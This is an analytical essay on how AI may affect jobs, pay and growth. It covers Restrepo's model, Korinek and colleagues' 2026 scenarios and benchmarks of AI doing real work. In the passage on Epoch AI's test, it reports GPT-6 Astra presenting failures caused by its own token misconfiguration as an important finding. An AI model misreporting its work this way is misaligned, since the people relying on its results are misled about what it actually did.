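AI needs one unit of compute to do a unit of design and four to do a unit of building. A house made entirely by AI therefore takes five units, and each unit of compute is worth 0.2 houses. A person who designs saves one unit of compute and would earn 0.2 houses. A person who builds saves four and earns 0.8, so everyone builds. Once there are more than 100 units of compute (Q), output is

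houses = 0.2 × (Q + 400)

where 400 is the compute that 100 builders save. People and compute now add to output separately, although every house still needs both design and building.

| Compute (Q) | Houses | Pay per person | AI's share of the work | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 200 | 120 | 0.8 | 58% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 280 | 0.8 | 82% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,080 | 0.8 | 98% | 4% |

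All 100 people have jobs in every row. Pay is higher than before AI, but it stops growing, so the labour share tends towards zero as output rises. AI does more than half the work well before its owners receive more than half the income.

AI software can improve without lowering pay. If AI needed half as much compute for both tasks, a builder would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as many houses, so the builder's pay would stay at 0.8. If AI needed less compute only for building, pay would fall, reaching 0.5 when building took the same compute as design. People therefore earn more if they can do work that is hard for AI relative to other work.

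Accessory work has the same cap but usually pays less. If replicating a musician took 20 units of compute, her pay could not exceed four houses. She might earn only one, because audiences already have plenty of musicians. She would keep her job at that wage, because the compute needed to replace her would be worth four times as much elsewhere. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work could survive in this way, but its pay would not keep rising.

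### Why average pay doesn't fall

Restrepo also argues that people as a group can't earn less than they did before AI. If they did, a representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This would raise total output, because they would produce more there than they contribute outside. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output, so average pay must be at least as high as before.

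In the housing economy, ten people who moved to such a zone would make five houses a year and give up pay worth eight houses. The argument rules out losses for workers on average, but not for every individual. It also compares an economy that has AI with one that has none. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, object that today's economy is already partly automated. They find it unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest, and they cite historical evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

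The housing economy shows how that could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 units of compute, and AI can design houses but can't yet build them. All 100 people then work as builders and produce 100 houses. There is far more compute than design work, so compute earns nothing and each person earns one house. When AI learns to build, output rises to 280 houses, but pay falls 20%, to 0.8 houses per person. That is still more than the 0.5 houses each person earned without AI.

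Restrepo accepts that such drops can happen when compute is plentiful and each advance in software lets AI take over a task immediately. If compute is scarce, employers automate each task gradually as more chips arrive, and total wages rise throughout. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because some tasks lack software and others lack affordable compute.

### Growth that follows compute

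Once AI can do all bottleneck work, output eventually grows as fast as compute. This takes a while to become true. In the housing economy, doubling compute from 200 to 400 units raises output by only a third, while doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises output by 96%. If AI also does the science, growth is

g_output = g_compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at 2, compute that grows 20% a year makes output grow 30% a year. Growth doesn't keep accelerating unless the growth of compute does.

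Restrepo calculates a limit on labour's share of income by comparing the computing power of human brains with that of the world's chips. His range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second per brain gives about 10^25 to 10^28 for eight billion people. His figure of 10^21 for the world's computing capacity is out of date, since Epoch AI's estimates imply at least 7 × 10^21 for AI chips alone in 2025. If that total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the human total after about 7 to 15 years. Until then, under his formula, people could earn more than half of all income even if AI could already do every job. A ten-year forecast of the labour share would therefore depend mostly on how much computing it takes to do a person's work.

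Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for taking the growth of compute as given, since companies have to find it worthwhile to buy the chips. They point out that ordinary processors have been improving more slowly for two decades. That evidence is less persuasive for AI, because the capacity of AI chips has grown fast. They also cite Svanberg and colleagues, who studied tasks that computer vision can already do and found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

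### When customers want a person

Restrepo's cap rests on the assumption that enough compute can replace anyone. He defends this with the example of therapy. A patient might prefer a human therapist, but might change their mind if an AI system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. If humans still had some advantage, AI would only need more compute to match it.

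Thompson and colleagues reply that sport would lose its point without human athletes. They concede that this hardly affects growth, because an economy can grow without automating sport. But it could matter a great deal for the labour share. If people spent a constant fraction of their rising incomes on things only a human can provide, pay for that work would grow with the economy and the labour share would not reach zero. Thompson and colleagues note that spending has shifted towards health care, education and entertainment as incomes have risen. Many customers in those fields might want a person, although nobody knows how many would pay much more for one.

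In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin doubt that the labour share would fall very close to zero within a century of such AI. Benzell gives at least a 90% chance of a very large fall, to between 5% and 20%, but less than a 10% chance of a fall below 1%. To illustrate why some labour income might remain, he cites a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual priest, but he also thinks a share below 1% is unlikely.

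Another way to keep the labour share above zero is to assume that making AI always takes some human work. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, people help to produce AI as well as use it. The wages of workers who compete with AI fall during the transition but eventually settle at a constant fraction of GDP and start rising again. Restrepo's AI needs no human input, so his model has no such floor under the labour share. The models differ on whether AI companies will always need staff, and the feedback models of AI research assume that at some point they won't.

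### Scarce resources and the owners of compute

Land and raw materials are a more serious problem for the claim that average pay can't fall. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for wood, metal and energy. Benzell thinks AI could use up so much that people would have little left to work with. He gives a 30% chance that average real wages will be lower a century after such AI arrives, and Fradkin gives a 20% chance.

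Restrepo acknowledges the problem but argues that AI could help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and income from scarce resources taken together would still rise. That higher total would benefit people who own land, but a tenant whose wage fell while the rent went up would still be worse off.

Neither model deals with who owns the compute. Ide and Talamàs also assume that every firm has access to the same AI, arguing that competition moves compute to the best model available. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) questions this kind of assumption, warning that people and companies may differ in whether they have agents, how good the agents are and how many they can run. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how income is divided, in which case workers might not receive what their work is worth.

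Both models also leave out the time people need to change jobs. With basic agents, a third of all people stop working under a solver, instantly and without retraining. In reality, some would be out of work for months or years.

Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute through a universal payment, or treating compute as a public resource. In the last row of the housing table, workers earn 80 houses in total and the owners of compute receive 2,000. Sharing the compute income equally would give each person 20 houses a year on top of the 0.8 they earn. Without a payment, someone who owned no compute would have only their wage of 0.8.

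## Three scenarios for work and output from 2026 to 2030

The two models of AI agents show where jobs and pay could settle, but not when. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the transition in the US economy month by month to the start of 2030, under three sets of assumptions called modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year.

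The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. The five economists attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and write that nobody can yet rule any of them out.

### From cheaper tasks to higher output

The model divides workers into two groups. *Cognitive* occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of American workers, and AI affects only their tasks. The other group is everyone else, such as builders and drivers. The model does not include advances in robotics.

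Four quantities describe AI:

- *m* is the share of all tasks in the economy that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- *d* is the fraction of the work on those tasks that people actually do with AI or hand over to it.
- *a* is the cost saving each time, in logarithms. A value of 0.30 means 26% cheaper, and 0.80 means 55% cheaper.
- ψ is the fraction of uses in which AI does the task alone instead of helping a worker.

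The product m·d is the share of the economy's work that involves AI. Multiplying it by the saving gives the rise in productivity, or *total factor productivity* (TFP):

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 · m · d · a

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

Output rises by more than that when AI replaces workers, because capital takes over their old tasks and they can produce something else:

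output gain per worker ≈ m·d·a + (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d − (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a − σ·(0.4/0.6)·Δr

Here ρ is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates, and Δr is the percentage rise in the cost of renting capital. The first term is the cost saving, and the second is the work that moves from people to capital. The third lowers the total because customers buy only a little more of whatever gets cheaper, and the fourth lowers it because capital becomes scarcer. In the substantial scenario, the terms are 5.4%, 6.8%, −2.0% and −1.5%, which add up to about 8.6%. The full simulation, which includes unemployment, gives 8.3%.

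Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5. People and AI are perfect substitutes within a single piece of work, but the σ of 0.5 also applies between two pieces of the same kind of work, such as a contract that a lawyer reviews and one that AI reviews. This is odd, because most clients would switch to the cheaper review. The assumption protects human jobs in the model, since cheap AI work can draw few customers away from human work.

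### How displaced workers find other jobs

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers at the old wage. Most of these workers would keep their jobs if pay immediately fell far enough, but in the model pay closes only half of the gap to that lower level each year. Firms therefore stop replacing people who quit and lay off any remaining surplus.

Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but they are worse at finding one outside their own. A cognitive worker's chance of finding a job in a given month is

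f = h_C + μ·h_N

where h_C and h_N are the hiring rates in cognitive and other occupations, and μ is a discount for searching in an unfamiliar field. In normal times, about 23% of unemployed people find a job each month and one in seven of those changes group, which implies a μ of 0.17. Korinek and colleagues lower μ to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one. They argue that moving will be harder when many people with similar skills are searching at once. They also note that managers and professionals rarely leave cognitive work even now.

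In the substantial scenario, employment in the other occupations would be nearly 8% higher by 2030 if workers could move freely. It rises by only 4.6% because some people are still searching for work and others have stayed in cognitive jobs at lower relative pay.

The speed at which pay adjusts has a very large effect on unemployment, as the results for the extreme scenario show.

| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
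|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half of the gap in one year (the value used) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Half of the gap in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for this speed. The headline unemployment rate of 11.9% is therefore of little use on its own. Cognitive workers lose heavily in every row, through lower pay or lost jobs.

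### What separates the scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how widely people use it. They differ in these inputs:

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI (m·d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
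| Cost saving per task | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Uses in which AI works alone (ψ) | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The 14% comes from a measure in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* that combines a US government list of tasks with records of how people use Claude and ratings of what language models could speed up. The 10% is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey. About 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks.

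If these starting values are roughly right, the decade in Barak's claim has already begun. In an economy with 160 million workers, 1.4% of the work equals the work of about 2.2 million people. Even if AI did only half of that work on its own, it would replace about a million workers, ten times Barak's starting point of 100,000. From mid-2026 to 2030, AI's share of work grows about 1.3-fold a year in the modest scenario, 1.8-fold in the substantial one and 2.4-fold in the extreme one. Starting from one million, the number of workers replaced would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to meet Barak's claim, so the substantial scenario is just fast enough while it lasts.

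The next table gives the results for the start of 2030. The first row and the row on moves between occupations are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work that involves AI | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
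| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Workforce that has moved to other occupations | 0% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

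Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so today's economic statistics can't show which path the country is on.

In the extreme scenario, about 13% of the workforce leaves cognitive jobs, but only about 5% has found other work by 2030. Pay for builders, drivers and carers rises by a third because their work has become scarce relative to everything else. Total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive workers. They add that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

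### The capital these scenarios need

More than half of the extra output comes from extra capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. US output is a little over $30 trillion a year, and the model's capital stock is normally about 3.5 times yearly output, so the extra capital is worth roughly $65 trillion, or about $19 trillion for each year from mid-2026. By comparison, Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* puts this year's capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle at just over $800 billion.

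The same arithmetic gives about $16 trillion of extra capital in the substantial scenario and $2.7 trillion in the modest one. The modest figure is nearly $800 billion a year, so only the modest scenario fits the current pace of investment.

The model permits such large increases because its supply of capital depends only on the rate of return. If the cost of renting capital rises by 1%, the stock grows by 3%, with no construction time and no limit on saving. Korinek and colleagues say this produces more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would. They defend the choice by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two with money from around the world.

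If the capital stock grew by only 1% instead of 3%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% above the path without AI, not 32%. Average pay would be 9% below that path instead of 10% above it. Even then, the economy would need nearly $40 trillion of extra capital. The extreme scenario's figures for growth and average pay are therefore probably too high, given its own assumptions about AI. The main exception would be if AI were much cheaper than Korinek and colleagues assume, because cheaper AI would need less capital for the same work. They assume a saving of 55%, so AI costs 45% as much as a person. In Epoch AI's figures for debugging, GPT-5 costs a fifth as much as an engineer or less.

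### Why low forecasts are so low

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in a 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He expects AI to raise TFP by about 0.06% a year, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Korinek and colleagues describe the GDP gain in their modest scenario as only slightly above his estimate. But that scenario raises TFP by 0.7% by 2030, which would take more than eleven years at 0.06% a year.

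The modest scenario is of the same order of magnitude as forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The substantial scenario is closer to forecasts that banks, consultancies and the Penn Wharton Budget Model have published since 2023. In one of these, Briggs and Kodnani forecast that annual labour productivity growth would be about 1.5 percentage points higher.

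Acemoglu's estimate and the extreme scenario can differ by a factor of more than 20 while using nearly the same formula, because the formula multiplies three inputs. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks AI affects rises 2.5-fold, the use of AI on those tasks threefold, and the saving (in logarithms) 2.7-fold, which together make the productivity gain 20 times as large. The next table separates what AI can do from how much people use it.

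| TFP gain by the simple formula | People use AI for 20% of the work it could affect | People use it for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays as it was in mid-2026 (m = 14%, saving 26%) | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| AI improves as in the extreme scenario (m = 50%, saving 55%) | 4.8% | 14.4% |

Ten years of growth at Acemoglu's rate would add up to 0.6%, close to the top-left cell. His forecast therefore roughly matches a scenario in which AI stops improving in 2026 and firms use it twice as much. If use rose sixfold instead, the gain would be only 1.5%. A forecaster who expects AI to keep improving would have to assume that employers will hardly use it to get a number as low as his.

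Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects something close to the bottom-left cell. He told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model* (2026), that AI will keep improving very fast but will spread through the economy more slowly than people think. With these inputs, AI would be involved in 10% of all work by 2030, slightly less than in the substantial scenario.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model, which gave a similar result, a median GDP gain of 8.6%. The typical respondent thought that by 2030 AI would match professionals on six of eight listed tasks, which ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. But cognitive workers expected AI to be able to do the work in only 27% of their own working hours. That would put m at about 17%, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own jobs AI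 can do, or they may know more about those jobs than about the listed tasks.

### From 2030 to 2036

AI is not the main source of labour by 2030 in any of the three scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, it is involved in 30% of all work and does 27% alone.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because robots could change the outlook after that. But their formulas for m and d are S-shaped curves that anyone can extend to later years. The table below extends them arithmetically and is not a forecast by the economists.

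| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that involves AI, 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Work that involves AI, 2036 | 16% | 51% | 62% |
| Work that AI does alone, 2036 | 8% | 38% | 56% |

On the extreme path, AI is involved in half of all work by late 2031 and does half of all work alone about a year later. On the substantial path, it still does less than two-fifths of all work alone in 2036, so whether it is the main source of labour depends on whether the work people do with AI is counted as AI's.

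The result also depends on how much work is cognitive. The curves can't rise above 62.4%, the share of workers in cognitive occupations. But that group includes nurses and kindergarten teachers, who must do much of their work in person. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public web page for the model, even gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move into. Jones and Tonetti assumed that only half of labour income pays for cognitive tasks. Under that assumption, AI without robots could do at most half of all work, however fast it improved.

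### Reactions since September

Anthropic published some of its reviewers' objections along with the model. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Those occupations could avoid shrinking if cheaper legal or software work brought in enough new customers, but the model practically rules this out with σ at 0.5.

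More than one reviewer also thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Research receives a slightly rising share of GDP with or without AI, so a larger economy funds more research, but the results take decades to build up. In this model, better research never improves AI itself. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the economists enter the effects of such improvement as assumptions. The model therefore can't show whether the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure is strong enough to produce the extreme scenario.

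The model also omits other effects that would make the results worse for workers. When people lose their jobs they spend less, so other businesses need fewer staff. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not include this effect. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* objected that the model also leaves out a possible collapse in AI investment. Its reporter found that the most extreme settings of the online version give an unemployment rate of nearly 30%.

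Anthropic went public two months after publishing the scenarios, at a value of $1.5 trillion. It suggested in its filing a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. Truthdig argues that forecasts like the extreme scenario help to keep investment flowing. Anthropic benefits if investors believe in that scenario, which is a good reason to check its inputs. But the paper lists every input with its source, and the company's staff disagree about the outlook. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of 10–20% unemployment, a range that includes the extreme scenario's 11.9%, as Mediafax noted in *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, one of the five economists, did not expect disruption on that scale or timetable. Business Insider reported in *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn't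 convinced by Anthropic CEO's warning* (2026) that Acemoglu was not convinced by Amodei's warnings about office jobs either.

The extreme scenario has since received more attention than the other two. In October, Clark said at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year. *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, in Financial Express, reported this as a scenario in which AI performs almost all knowledge-based tasks. In the paper's version, AI affects 80% of cognitive work but is involved in only 48% of it. The $44 trillion figure also depends on AI more than doubling productivity on those tasks, working alone nine times out of ten and creating no new tasks for people.

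## Whether AI systems can yet replace workers, and how fast employers use them

Both the extreme scenario and Barak's model assume that AI's quality keeps rising and that employers soon adopt it. By late 2026, AI systems were improving quickly, but the best still failed most of the freelance projects in one large test, and fewer than a quarter of US firms used AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

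Barak took his growth rate from METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance of success is 50%.

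The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people METR pays have no previous knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the code might finish it much sooner.

The 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a doubling every four and a half months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time, from January 2026, were 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months. All of these except the 196-day figure are shorter than the six months that Barak assumed.

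In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks that long, so one or two results can move the end of the curve a lot. The true horizon could be 20 hours or 100, so it is hard to tell whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

### Success half the time, and success four times in five

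Few employers would keep a worker who failed half of their assignments, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. When METR first published results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 14.5 hours and the 80% horizon was 63 minutes. (METR corrected an error in its method in March, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models.) The table extends the curve through the two originally published points to higher success rates.

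| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the bottom one is hardly believable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that is right, demanding more reliability delays when AI can do a given job but doesn't slow progress after that.

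If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 14 times. The agent fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones, so failure depends heavily on the type of task as well as its length. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

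METR's tasks are tidier than real work and need less background knowledge, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job with an eight-hour day. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a computer can't score. An agent performed substantially worse when METR had people judge its work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

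### What an unreliable agent costs

An unreliable agent can still be worth using if someone checks its work and has it try again. In this invented example, an agent costs $5 for work that would take a person an hour, and an engineer costs $75 an hour. Both prices are within Epoch AI's ranges for debugging. The agent gets each hour's worth of work right 90% of the time, one mistake spoils the whole job, and the engineer needs 12 minutes to check each hour's worth. If the job is wrong, the agent starts over.

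| Length of job | Chance of no mistakes | Average number of attempts | Cost with the agent | Cost with the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 1.1 | $22 | $75 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1.5 | $122 | $300 |
| 8 hours | 43% | 2.3 | $372 | $600 |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.4 | $1,727 | $1,200 |

The agent is cheaper for jobs of up to about 12.5 hours. Even if the agent were free, that limit would rise only to about 15 hours, because most of the cost is the engineer's time. Halving the error rate to 5% an hour would raise the limit to about 26 hours. Better reliability would therefore do much more than falling token prices to make the agent cheaper for long jobs.

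The example also shows that counting an agent as a whole worker leaves out the time people spend checking its work. For an eight-hour job, the engineer spends an average of 3.7 hours checking, so the agent saves 4.3 hours of human work. It is worth about half a worker on jobs of that length, although any calculation based on tokens or running time would count it as a whole one.

Checking after every hour would keep the cost at $22 per hour of work for a job of any length if mistakes are visible straight away, but a flaw in a program's design may not appear until the program is nearly finished. Retries also help only if the agent fails by chance. If the agent always gets the eight-hour job wrong and the employer hands it to the engineer after two attempts, the total cost is $920, over 50% more than if the engineer had done the job from the start.

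Some tests now measure consistency directly. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An analyst who relied on the model would still have to check every answer, because nothing shows which questions it answers reliably.

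### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

METR's tasks are scored automatically, unlike most office work, so Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the background information and use the necessary tools, as an employee would. Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

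Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart.

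An AI model that scores 65% may be able to do much less than 65% of the work. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need a chance of almost 97% on each. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can improve for a long time before an employer can hand over the task, and then become reliable enough quite suddenly.

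Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models in the November round also fell short of the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this test, there was still no AI system that could take over a research job at Epoch AI. The test covers a handful of tasks at one small organisation, and a company with more routine work might find more tasks to give to AI.

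### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. It has 240 projects that clients bought from freelancers, including architectural drawings, animation, audio editing and data analysis. According to the United Nations University, the average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

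The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports a slightly higher figure for Claude Fable 5 and says that result came eight months after the 2.5% one. Some of the gain came from better software for giving the models tools and managing their work.

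The success rate doubled about every three months, in line with METR's recent figures, but the share of projects that AI could *not* do fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%. That is a fall of about 20% a year, twice Barak's cautious figure for the unautomated share (u) but far below his fast figure of 75%. Two measurements are too few to tell which trend will continue, and the resulting forecasts differ widely. The success rate would reach 50% after another seven months if the odds of success kept growing at the same pace, but after 28 months if AI kept taking over the same fraction of the remaining projects each month.

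An agent that completes 15.8% of projects is also worth less than 15.8% of a freelancer. The client has to inspect every project, because they don't know in advance which will succeed, and still needs a freelancer for the rest. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that when the index launched, 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. An inspector can spot a missing file quickly, but judging whether an architectural drawing is good enough takes nearly as much skill as drawing it.

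### Higher and lower scores elsewhere

AI systems score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the 2025 study, the best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index at that time scored below 3%.

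The main reason is that GDPval tasks come with everything the model needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) review both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and argue that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Finding out what a client wants, and which of several spreadsheets is the right one, is often a large part of a job. GDPval scores are therefore better evidence of how much AI can help a worker who has already gathered the material than of whether it can replace that worker.

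OpenAI has since built a second version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens. That is steady progress in a couple of months, but we can't tell from the gain alone how close the model is to a professional. OpenAI also ran this test itself, on its own model.

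GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, requires models to search for the facts they need. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, so the tasks are harder than typical office work. The finance tasks are set in a mock takeover of a snack company, with around 2,000 files to search. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work when the test came out in early November, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

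| Test | Kind of work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx | Long expert tasks in 11 high-value fields | 12% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects averaging 29 hours | 15.8% of projects |
| Agents' Last Exam | Assignments from working professionals | About 25% of tasks |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Research, writing and graphics | 65% of requirements, no complete task |

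PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives the figure for Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives the one for AutomationBench, and reports that Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly led Claude Fable 5.2. These results depend too much on the choice of tasks for an average to be meaningful, but they suggest that the share of work AI can do without supervision was well below half for long professional projects and higher for routine office procedures.

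Estimates are higher still when tasks are shorter and the standard is lower. Mertens and colleagues asked whether a manager would accept the AI's text without edits, and found improvements of up to 11 percentage points a year. Fortune (2026) reported that they expect AI to succeed on 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029. But this standard requires only "minimally sufficient" work, and they add that automation may be some way off where errors are costly.

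### What the strongest demonstrations show

Tests with fixed tasks may miss what a new model can do. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). He asked the model to set up a business that would earn $20,000 a year with 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues, but it is unclear whether anyone will pay for the newsletter.

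Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Even within his definition, he finds areas where the model is much worse than people. He no longer attributes these gaps to simple errors, so they may be harder for an employer to notice.

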